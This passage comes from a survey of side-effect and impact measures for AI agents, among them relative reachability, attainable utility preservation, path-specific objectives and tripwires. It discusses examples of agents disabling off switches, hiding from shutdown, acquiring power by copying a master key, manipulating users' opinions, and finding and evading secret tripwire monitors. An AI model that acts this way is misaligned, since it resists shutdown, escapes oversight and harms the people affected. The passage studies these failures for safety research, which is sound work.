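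Janzing and colleagues also warn that a group of arrows can be strong even if each arrow in it has zero strength. Suppose an agent sends the same yes-or-no command over three cables to a machine that follows the majority. Cutting any one cable makes no difference because the other two still form a majority. Each cable therefore has a strength of 0, and an auditor who tested them one at a time would find no leak. Cutting all three removes the agent's control, and if yes and no are equally common, the group has a strength of 1 bit.

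*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives a version of the measure that scores an agent's influence in one state at a time. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that arrow strength doesn't distinguish influence that a variable passes on from influence that originates in it. An assistant that forwards its user's rude email therefore gets the same score as one that wrote the email unprompted.

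### One leak and a thousand

Suppose an action raises the probability of some outside event, such as a fire in a particular house, from 0.10 to 0.12. *Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all outcomes:

½ (|0.12 − 0.10| + |0.88 − 0.90|) = 0.02

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

0.12 · log₂(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 · log₂(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.003 bits

This is a tenth of what the fan and the algae shared by coincidence, so a real leak can look much smaller than a false one.

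If the action does the same to 1,000 houses whose fires are independent, no house's probability of fire changes by more than 0.02, but the expected number of fires rises from 100 to 120. Divergences of independent variables add, so the total is about 3 bits. Someone who saw which houses burned would typically find that pattern about eight times as probable if the agent had acted as if it had done nothing.

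| Leak | Largest total variation in one variable | Joint divergence | Extra events expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event, from 10% to 12% | 0.02 | 0.003 bits | 0.02 |
| 1,000 independent events, each from 10% to 12% | 0.02 | 3 bits | 20 |
| One event, from 10% to 97% | 0.87 | 3 bits | 0.87 |

A limit on the most affected variable treats one slightly riskier house the same as a thousand such houses. A limit on the sum detects the effect on the thousand houses but gives it the same score as one house that the agent has almost certainly set on fire. The sum also saturates once the list contains billions of variables that the agent barely affects. A designer therefore needs both limits or a better list. If the list includes the total number of fires in the city, a form of coarse-graining, that variable has a total variation of about 0.69, so even a limit on the most affected variable detects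 the leak.

Adding up separate divergences is correct only if the variables are independent. If the list contains a thousand records of the same fire, the sum is still 3 bits, but the joint divergence is 0.003 bits.

### Wanted and unwanted paths

An agent's influence can also reach a single variable by both a wanted and an unwanted path. A system that recommends posts can get clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing their opinions until they are easier to please. Comparing clicks with and without the agent's action measures both effects together.

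A *path-specific effect* separates them. It is the change in the outcome when the action's influence travels only along chosen arrows, while everything else behaves as if the agent had taken a default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a training goal. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. Write Z for the delicate part and ā for the default action. The agent then maximises

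U(a, Z_ā)

This is the utility of taking action a if Z took the value it would have had under ā. In effect, the agent plans as if it couldn't influence people's opinions.

Some invented numbers, in clicks per 100 posts, show how this changes the agent's choice:

| Posts shown | Clicks if opinions stayed as under the default | Actual clicks | Change in opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 40 | 40 | None |
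| Informative | 55 | 55 | None |
| Persuasive | 45 | 70 | Large |
| Inflammatory | 60 | 65 | Large |

An ordinary agent chooses persuasive posts, which earn 30 more clicks than the default. The path-specific objective excludes 25 of those clicks because they come from changed opinions. An agent with this objective would choose informative posts if there were no inflammatory ones. But people would click on inflammatory posts even with their old opinions, so the agent chooses those, and opinions still change as a side effect.

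Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear from many sides and can think for themselves, but they know of no way to prove that a system is stable.

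*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an *impact incentive*, which covers side effects as well as intended effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy, if every policy that is best for its goal leaves W more than a chosen distance from where the baseline would have left it. In a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph that marks the agent's decision and its utility, an impact incentive on W is possible exactly when arrows lead from the decision to both W and the utility. W doesn't have to lie on a path from the decision to the utility, as it does for an *instrumental control incentive*, where changing W helps the agent.

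The path-specific objective removes the control incentive on opinions, but an impact incentive may remain. An impact penalty reduces the impact on opinions. In the example, a penalty of 20 clicks for a large change in opinions lowers the score of persuasive posts to 50 and inflammatory ones to 45, so the agent chooses informative posts. However, as Carey notes, the penalty makes opinions a cause of the agent's score, which gives the agent a reason to control them to keep them near the baseline.

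Carey recommends a path-specific objective if the worry is deliberate manipulation and people should remain free to discover new interests. An impact penalty suits cases where designers know how W should behave and want the agent to protect it, for example by suppressing posts from people trying to lead users into extremism. But with an inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalized for letting those people succeed.

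Path-specific effects are also hard to measure. Once the persuasive posts have changed people's opinions, nobody can observe what those people would have clicked on with their old opinions. Farquhar and colleagues say experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step. Carey cites later work in which Carroll and colleagues infer the missing clicks from gradual shifts in behaviour, using extra assumptions. A penalty that compares the distributions of opinions under two policies avoids the problem, because a company could randomly assign users to the policies and survey both groups.

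The control incentive also depends on how someone draws the diagram. Carey gives a Q-learning example, credited to Paul Christiano. If the whole system counts as an agent seeking reward, the future state lies between its decision and its reward, so there can be a control incentive. If the agent is only the part that picks the highest-valued action from a table, the future state becomes a side effect and the incentive disappears, even though the machine is the same. Carey's criterion for an impact incentive is the safer test for an auditor because both diagrams still allow one.

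### People who read the output

An agent that only writes text still affects the world through its readers. Suppose an agent studies photographs of a bridge and reports a dangerous crack. An engineer closes the bridge, and 20,000 drivers a day take another route. If the permitted list contains only the report, the diverted traffic counts as leakage, even though the report was meant to get an unsafe bridge closed. If the list contains everything the engineer decides, an agent could frighten her into closing every bridge in the city without exceeding its limits.

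A path-specific comparison can separate the effect of the facts in the report from the effect of its wording. The position and depth of the crack should influence the engineer, but an urgent tone or flattery shouldn't. Influence through tone is a real concern, since the language model in the MONA loan experiment learned to pass on an applicant's nationality through the tone of a summary. Designers could randomly give engineers either the agent's report or a plain version with the same facts, then compare their decisions. Any difference is leakage through the wording. Designers could also prevent most of this leakage by making the agent fill in a form with only two numbers, the crack's position and depth.

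Restricting an agent's output limits how precisely it can steer its readers. If it can influence them only through its answers, one yes-or-no answer gives it at most 1 bit of control, while 20 answers let it choose between about a million messages. But the number of bits doesn't limit the size of the consequences, because a single "no" can lead an engineer to close a bridge. Silence isn't always a neutral baseline either, because an engineer who expected a report may take its absence as bad news.

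### Boundaries around people

Designers could protect whatever lies inside certain boundaries instead of listing every variable an agent must leave alone. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once the blanket's state is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, which explains an idea by Andrew Critch, applies this to people. For example, light reaches the eyes, which are part of the boundary, and the eyes then influence the brain. Influence that gets inside without passing through the boundary is called infiltration and counts as a violation.

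If H is the person, B the boundary and E the environment, one way to test for infiltration at time t is to check whether

I(Hₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Hₜ, Bₜ) > 0

Here, I is mutual information. The condition holds if knowing the environment, as well as the person and the boundary, helps us better predict the person's next state.

Real blankets leak (the post's example is airborne viruses), so designers would have to decide how much leakage is normal. If the variables describe fixed places, a person's blanket can also change when they move. Commenters discuss a grasshopper whose blanket changes radically whenever it jumps. An AI would also have to find the blankets, and the post suggests doing this by inferring the world's causal structure from data.

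The formula also has the fault shown in the pump example. Suppose a machine injects someone with a sedative exactly when she frowns. The frown is part of her boundary and already reveals whether the machine will inject her, so the formula returns 0. Cutting the arrow, as Janzing and colleagues do, would detect the injection.

A more basic objection is that much of the harm people suffer comes through the permitted channel. One commenter argues that knowing an attacker can only reach you through your senses doesn't help much. Lies and threats enter through the eyes and ears, which the boundary allows. An AI that locked away all the food would starve people without crossing anyone's boundary. Markov blankets may therefore help rule out poisoning and surgery without consent, but not manipulation or deprivation.

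### Tripwires in distant places

Designers could also watch a few places that no legitimate task should affect, such as an asteroid, the Earth's core or a remote spot on the other side of the planet. The agent receives a large penalty if it changes any of these *tripwire variables*, and the designers keep their locations secret. An agent that dismantles the planet for raw materials will disturb some of them.

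If a plan disturbs a fraction f of all the candidate places and the designers have chosen k of them at random, the probability of setting off at least one tripwire is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With 50 tripwires, a plan that disturbs 5% of the places has a 92% chance of setting off at least one, but a plan that disturbs 0.1% has only about a 5% chance. Distant tripwires also share the weakness of Io's rotation in the twenty billion questions, since a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth would not affect the asteroid or the core.

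Keeping the tripwires secret helps only until the agent finds them. Monitoring needs sensors, records and people who know about them, and a capable agent might discover all of these. It could then keep the tripwires from being triggered while changing everything else. Until then, an agent that maximises its expected score will treat every candidate place as carrying a small part of the penalty. Secret tripwires therefore work like a measure that sums effects over all the candidate places, and they also tend to overlook a severe effect in one place.

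Some versions of the proposal penalise mutual information between the AI and the distant place instead of changes to that place. This brings back the floodgate problem. An AI that was certain to blow up the asteroid would have no mutual information with it, because the asteroid's fate would be the same whatever else was true of the AI.

### Impact and harm

Leakage counts every change outside the permitted list, including welcome ones. Harm requires a judgement about which outcomes are worse. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use a common definition under which a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Let Y be 1 if the person is well off and 0 if not. The expected *counterfactual harm* of decision d₁, compared with a default d₀, is

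E[max(0, Y_d₀ − Y_d₁)]

Curing a patient who would have died under the default has a large impact but does no harm. Taking the maximum also prevents one person's gain from cancelling another's loss, as can happen with an average.

Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 fall ill under the default and 120 fall ill if the agent acts. The same 100 people may fall ill either way, with the agent harming another 20, or the agent may save all of the original 100 and make 120 different people ill. The illness rates are the same in both cases, so no experiment that puts each person in only one group can distinguish them. The counterfactual harm is somewhere between 2% and 12% of the town.

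(The limits that Bellot and colleagues print for this quantity would put it between 78% and 88%, although only 12% of people fall ill at all. The formula appears to use the share of people who are well off after the action where it needs the share who aren't. With that change, it gives 2% to 12%.)

They also define a *causal harm gap*. Among cases where the agent took the default and nothing bad happened, it is the probability that the other decision would have caused harm. If there are only two decisions, and the agent chooses between them using only the context that observers also see, their limits simplify to

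(h₁ − h₀) / (1 − h₀) ≤ gap ≤ h₁ / (1 − h₀)

where h₁ is the rate of harmful outcomes after the action and h₀ the rate under the default. For the town, the gap is between 2.2% and 13.3%.

### What behaviour reveals

Bellot and colleagues want to know what an outside observer can infer about the AI's beliefs. In their formulas, harm means the harm implied by the AI's internal model of the world. The observer sees only the circumstances, the AI's decisions and the outcomes. To infer beliefs from these, they assume that the AI is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The observed rates then limit the possible size of the harm gap, but usually don't determine it. Two AIs could behave identically in the town while one expects to harm 20 people and the other 120.

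An evaluation that treats the agent as a black box can estimate leakage into a population by running trials with the action and with the default. If the lower limit on the harm gap is above zero, the action must be causing some harm. But a lower limit of zero doesn't show that the action is harmless. If 100 people fell ill with the action and 100 without it, the trial would find no difference, even though the action might have harmed 100 people and saved 100 others. Testers can partly avoid this problem with software that they can restore to an earlier state and run again, because they can see both outcomes of the same case.

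Predicting the AI's behaviour in a new setting is even harder. In one example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments on patients whose blood pressure varies naturally. Doctors then consider using it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. One internal model that fits all the observations predicts good results for 80% of these patients with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. Another fits equally well but predicts 40% with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

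Bellot and colleagues prove that if an AI learns that part of its environment has changed, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision it might make next. Testing the AI in several environments where experimenters have fixed different variables narrows the possibilities, as long as the AI has learned the effects of its decisions in each. Knowing part of the causal graph narrows them further.

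## Can impact be measured by what remains possible afterwards?

A measure that adds up how far every particle travels might give moving a vase to another shelf a higher score than smashing it. People mind the smashing more because nobody can put flowers in the vase afterwards. Several impact measures therefore compare what an agent could still reach or achieve after an action, not how different the world looks.

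Measuring impact by what remains possible might also avoid the weather problem. A robot that crosses a street may change next year's storms, but growing wheat, building houses and painting cars stay about as easy as before. A change counts only if it opens or closes some option, so designers may not need to list twenty billion variables.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives another reason to protect options. Designers often write a poor reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. A better reward can stop a factory robot from going to the wrong part of the building, but it can't undo the damage if the robot has already broken an expensive machine. An agent that keeps many options open will probably preserve the one its designers turn out to want.

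### Getting back to the baseline

The simplest measure of this kind asks how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues start with the reachability of one state, y, from another, x:

Reach(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps from x to y under the policy π, and the maximum means that the agent takes the best route available. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability of ever getting there. *Unreachability* is then

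d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = 1 − Reach(sₜ; s′ₜ)

where sₜ is the actual state and s′ₜ the baseline.

This penalty reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does one thing it can't reverse, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. If a task requires an irreversible step, such as breaking an egg to make an omelette, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid other irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

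The Box gridworld tests for this fault. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the right. It can push the box back from the right, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, and the agent takes the shorter one.

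### Counting every state that drops out of reach

*Relative reachability* looks at every state the agent could have reached, not just the baseline state:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σₛ max(Reach(s′ₜ; s) − Reach(sₜ; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states. For each state s, the formula compares how reachable s is from the baseline with how reachable it is from the actual state, and averages the losses in reachability.

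Take a room with two places for the agent to stand and two vases, each either whole or broken. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are whole. If delay doesn't matter, the scores are:

| What the agent has broken | States still within reach | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| One vase | 4 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
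| Both vases | 2 | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

New options can't cancel lost ones, because the formula counts every gain as zero. Suppose the wind would have broken the second vase, and the agent saves that vase but breaks the first. It can then reach four states, the same number as if it had done nothing. But it can no longer reach the two states with the first vase whole and the second broken, so its penalty is 2/8 = 0.25.

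A measure that only counted options would miss the loss of one option if another replaced it. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection to *empowerment*, which is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state, or roughly how many outcomes the agent can reliably choose between. If an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment might stay the same. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too much on how the designers encode the agent's actions.

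Relative reachability only partly solves the problem of the hundred vases, though. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. That is 0.5 for one vase and just under 1 for a hundred. The order of events matters too. An agent that breaks three eggs for an omelette can no longer reach seven eighths of its states, and breaking a vase after that adds only another 1/16 to the penalty. If the penalty weight is 6, the agent loses 3 points for breaking the vase before cooking and less than 0.4 points for breaking it afterwards. It would therefore accept a 2-point detour around the vase on its way to the kitchen, but would break the vase on the way back rather than take the same detour. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That might keep the penalty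 for later damage from shrinking as much, but it would also require more information about what people want.

Outside a gridworld, relying on exact states also makes the measure saturate. Once a real robot has moved some air, it will never put every molecule back, so it loses access to nearly every exact state it could have reached. Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant for large worlds that gives partial credit of e^(−δ) for getting close to a state, where δ is the distance between the state the agent reaches and the target. Someone then has to choose how to measure that distance, which was also the difficulty with measuring changes in the world directly.

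The calculation also grows quickly, because it covers every pair of states. A room with 40 objects, each in one of two conditions, has about 10¹² states and 10²⁴ pairs. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure isn't practical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a smaller set of representative states.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner and colleagues give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its real task. The agent doesn't have to pursue them, but it learns how well it could. For auxiliary goal i, the action value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to achieve that goal. The penalty adds up the changes compared with the no-op, Ø:

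Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, Ø)|

The size of these values depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the total the agent could attain after a no-op:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, Ø)

The agent then maximizes

r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where r is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. The two measures are close relatives. If every state has its own auxiliary goal, worth 1 point for getting there, and the penalty counts only losses, AUP becomes a form of relative reachability.

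The vertical bars in the penalty mean that the agent pays for gains as well as losses. Some invented values for a factory robot with two auxiliary goals show the difference:

| Action | Value for painting | Value for deliveries | AUP penalty | Penalty for losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the forklift | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Copy the master key | 14 | 15 | 9 | 0 |

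The master key opens rooms with more paint and more parcels, so it helps with both goals. A penalty only for losses wouldn't penalize the robot for copying the key, but AUP penalizes copying it more than breaking the forklift. The same applies to money, computing power or anything else useful for many goals, so AUP discourages an agent from gaining power even if it hasn't damaged anything yet.

Turner and colleagues argue for penalizing an agent when it becomes more capable, even though its designers would be glad if it got better at what they want, because the designers also have to be able to correct it. Suppose people will switch the agent off unless it hides somewhere in the factory. In the do-nothing baseline the agent is off and can't achieve anything, so hiding increases its ability to achieve almost any goal. A penalty for any change in that ability discourages hiding, which a penalty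 for losses alone would not do.

Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every change can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing only losses does. An agent gains options by clearing a fallen shelf from its path, just as it would by disabling an off switch, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. Overman and Bayati still use the absolute change in their 2026 system, but they replace the action values with arbitrary scores.

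### Boxes, off switches and random goals

In the Box gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent 50 points for reaching the goal and deducted 1 point for each move. Without a penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner and got a hidden performance score of 0. With every baseline, the unreachability penalty also led to a score of 0, while the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties led to scores close to 1.

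In another gridworld, an off switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. When the baseline was doing nothing from the start of the episode, agents penalized only for losses in relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't hold in a similar gridworld where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

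Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five gridworlds. Three were versions of the Box level, the off-switch level and the conveyor belt with the vase. In the fourth, the agent can bump into a person who paces back and forth. In the fifth, a pallet is moving toward a person, and stopping it counts as interference. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and a hidden score deducted 2 points if it caused the side effect.

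The auxiliary goals were random. In each trial the researchers drew 30 of them (by default), each giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. To find out which parts of AUP mattered, they changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | Box stays out of corner | Avoids person | Leaves off switch alone | Doesn't put rescued vase back | Lets pallet pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
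| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without a world model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but this isn't good evidence that measuring attainable goals works better than measuring reachable states. The tested version used an inaction baseline and counted only losses, and AUP failed the same tests when given those features. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it uses their baseline and counts gains as well as losses.

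AUP without a world model failed the off-switch test because it compares the action with a single no-op. After one no-op, an agent rewarded for staying on could still disable the switch at the next step, so doing nothing barely seems to reduce the reward it can obtain. Turner and colleagues calculate that this comparison gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The full version of AUP avoids this problem by using inaction rollouts.

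The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' test, every agent with this baseline left the off switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent with the same baseline disabled it. Different penalty weights may explain this. Krakovna and colleagues kept the best of eight weights, most of them above 1. Turner and colleagues used a weight of 0.67 and found that their agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1.

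But a penalty weight λ above 1 makes this version of AUP useless for most of the other tasks. When the agent reaches its goal, the episode ends and it can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. All its auxiliary values drop to zero, so Penalty equals Scale and finishing the task earns 1 − λ. Since that is negative, the agent does better by never finishing. So if it doesn't disable the off-switch at these weights, that is probably because it no longer gains anything by staying on.

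Turner and colleagues report that five random goals were enough to produce careful behaviour. They argue that if an agent's ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to its ability to pursue another, designers would have to generate an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner calls the result surprising because random goals contain no information about the correct one.

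The small size of the gridworlds may have helped. In the room with two vases, an agent so patient that delay hardly matters does best on a random goal by going to the highest-valued state within reach and staying there. The highest of m random numbers between 0 and 1 is m/(m + 1) on average, so the agent can attain 8/9 while both vases are whole and 4/5 after breaking one. That drop of 10% is easily large enough to penalize. A room with ten vases has 2,048 states. Breaking one vase lowers the average from 2,048/2,049 to 1,024/1,025, a drop of only about 0.05%, because the agent can still reach 1,024 states. Adding more random goals doesn't help, since the average loss stays the same.

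Goals about particular things avoid this problem. If each vase has its own auxiliary goal, worth 1 point for every step at which that vase is whole, each broken vase makes one goal impossible to achieve. Turner and colleagues suggest something similar for more realistic settings. Designers could first train the agent to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets, then keep what it has learned about those goals when they give it a more ambitious task. The penalty would then cover anything that affected vases, floors or machines. Designers would not have to list each kind of damage, but they would still have to think of which things to protect.

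### Rewarding the agent for tasks it might get later

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derive a safety term from a simple explanation of why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. So alongside its task reward, the agent earns a bonus for staying able to complete possible future tasks:

bonus = β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ]

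F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and β is the weight. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at each step before that. In the experiments, each future task was to reach a particular state, and every state was equally likely. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the bonus would reward only reversibility and would have the same fault as unreachability.

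The bonus on its own gives the agent a reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a world with two states, x₀ and x₁. If the agent does nothing, the world moves from x₀ to x₁ and can never move back, but the agent can also hold it at x₀. Holding it there keeps both states within reach. The agent will do so if

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ at 0.99, the agent interferes unless a task involving x₁ is at least 100 times as likely as one involving x₀.

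To remove this incentive, the researchers add an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents then attempt the future task, and the real agent earns its bonus only when both have finished. The number of steps in the formula therefore becomes the larger of Nᵢ and N′ᵢ, where N′ᵢ is the number of steps the reference agent takes.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent would need three steps to complete a task. If the real agent needs five, its bonus for that task is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If it needs three, the bonus is about 0.73, and needing only two doesn't raise it, because the agent has to wait for the reference agent to finish. If the task is impossible for the reference agent, perhaps because a human has eaten the sushi by then, the bonus is zero whatever the real agent does. In a deterministic world this creates the same incentives as discounted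 relative reachability, since being slower than the reference agent reduces the bonus and being faster doesn't increase it. Later damage is therefore discounted here too.

The experiments include two levels based on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The agent has to collect coins, and it can get to them faster by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't retrieve them. Coins disappear once the agent has collected them, so the task itself is irreversible. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode (the vase here stands on the shortest path to the goal):

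| Safety term | Vase | Box | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding reversibility prevented damage only when the task required no irreversible action. Collecting the first coin was irreversible and lost the agent its whole reversibility reward, so it then pushed the boxes against the walls exactly as an agent without a safety term did. The future-task agent went around the boxes, because some possible tasks involved moving them. On the level too large for an exact calculation, using a neural network to estimate how quickly the agent could get from one state to another prevented about two thirds of the side effects. This result is promising but hardly reliable for such a small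 puzzle.

Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight more realistically than they had in 2018. They used the largest β at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. A designer could follow this rule without knowing the possible side effects in advance. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a heavy AUP penalty and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

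The proof that the filter removes all interference covers only deterministic worlds. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a person will walk into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases, but it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90%. If we ignore delays and assume that accidents happen independently in the real world and the reference world, the vase survives in both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the agent does nothing. If the agent blocks the person's way, the probability rises to 0.9, so the agent gains by interfering. The gain disappears if the same accidents happen in both worlds, because doing nothing then also gives 0.9. A simulator can replay the same random numbers in both worlds, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulation.

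### When the agent can't see everything

These methods assume that the agent knows the current state, but a real agent sees only part of the world. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that have to work with beliefs. A belief b is a probability distribution over the states the world might be in. The penalty compares the agent's belief before its action, b, with its belief afterwards, b′:

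(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Each of the k auxiliary utilities uᵢ gives a state a score between 0 and 1, and E_b is the average under the belief b. One utility might be 1 if the off switch works and 0 if it doesn't. If an action lowers the agent's estimated probability that the switch works from 0.9 to 0.6, that utility adds 0.3 to the sum.

This departs from the original AUP in two ways. The utilities score the states themselves, not what the agent could achieve from them, unless the designers build that into the score. Nayebi also assumes that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the old belief can serve as the baseline. In a sushi restaurant, the agent would be penalized for a dish that a human was going to eat anyway. It might also be penalized for learning something, such as whether a door is locked, because a human's answer would change its belief without changing the door.

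Low impact is one of five terms in the agent's utility. In descending order of weight, the terms reward the agent for deferring to humans, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of any of the other four. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions.

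Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single-round game in which an assistant can act at once and disable the off switch, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself down. He proves that the best policy under these weights is always to wait, keep the switch working, tell the truth, incur no impact penalty, and otherwise pursue the task. The proof assumes that the assistant can always find a truthful message that brings the impact penalty to zero. That seems doubtful if the human then approves a useful action such as painting a car, which changes something. The result also depends mostly on the weight on deference, which already prevents the assistant from acting without permission.

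Another theorem covers many rounds and allows for small errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning. It limits the probability that the agent will ever act without approval, lie or incur an impact penalty. The limit is the size of the errors, multiplied by a factor that depends on the gaps between the weights and by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

for T rounds. Nayebi says that the required gaps are possible only if γ is below 1/3 at best, and proposes limiting the size of rewards otherwise. (The condition appears to be stricter. The weights have to stay in order as they grow, which makes their total more than 4.5 times the weight on impact, and the gaps then require γ below 1/10.) At γ = 0.09, the agent almost ignores anything more than a step or two ahead, and the sum is about 136 for three rounds and almost 3 billion for ten. For comparison, Turner and colleagues used a γ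 of 0.996. Nayebi reports no experiments, so whether the belief-based penalty changes an agent's behaviour in practice remains untested.

### Whose options count?

Turner argues that impact, in the ordinary sense, is a change in people's ability to get what they want. This fits many everyday judgements, such as that losing a house key matters more than losing a button, and that a distant asteroid breaking up matters to hardly anyone. It also explains why Gandhi and Hitler could agree that the invasion of Poland had an impact, since it affected the plans of both.

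AUP, however, measures the *agent's* ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. Measuring what people could attain would require a model of their goals and abilities, so Turner uses the agent's ability as a substitute. In the factory this often works, because people and robots rely on the same things. If the agent wrecks the forklift, neither it nor the people there can move the parcels.

The substitute fails when an action reduces people's options but barely changes the agent's. Suppose a robot and a factory's owner can both use a printing press, and the robot changes the lock and keeps the only key. The robot could already print whatever its auxiliary goals required, so its ability to achieve them barely changes, but the owner can no longer print anything. Or suppose the robot throws away someone's only photographs of her parents. She would call that a large impact, but it wouldn't affect the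 robot's ability to paint or deliver parcels. The agents in Turner and colleagues' experiments did avoid bumping into a person, but their random goals assigned values to complete states of the gridworld, including the person's position. Goals about paint and parcels wouldn't protect people in this way.

AUP can also penalize changes that people hardly notice. It can penalize a robot for finding a spare battery, because the battery makes the robot better at nearly every goal, even though no one is worse off. If a robot would stay on by default, switching itself off at the end of the day removes all its options, which is the largest possible loss, although its owner can do as much as before.

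An agent that wants to take over a factory or a country will usually have to become much more capable first, and AUP penalizes that gain whatever the agent plans to do with it. This is the best defence of the substitute, which was never meant to be accurate about photographs. Turner has since come to see the pursuit of power as the worst danger from goal-directed agents, and the agent's own ability is the natural thing to measure if that is the concern. The lock on the printing press is still a problem, because an agent can deprive people of control over something without gaining much use of it. But doing so on a large scale would probably require abilities that AUP would penalize the agent for gaining.

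Designers could instead measure people's options directly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, so that the tasks people care about count for more. This would protect the photographs if someone had told the agent about them. But it would still measure whether the agent, rather than its owner, could complete those tasks. It would therefore miss the owner's loss of access when the robot has the only key to the printing press, because the robot could still complete every printing job its owner might ask for.

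## Do these measures work outside small grid worlds?

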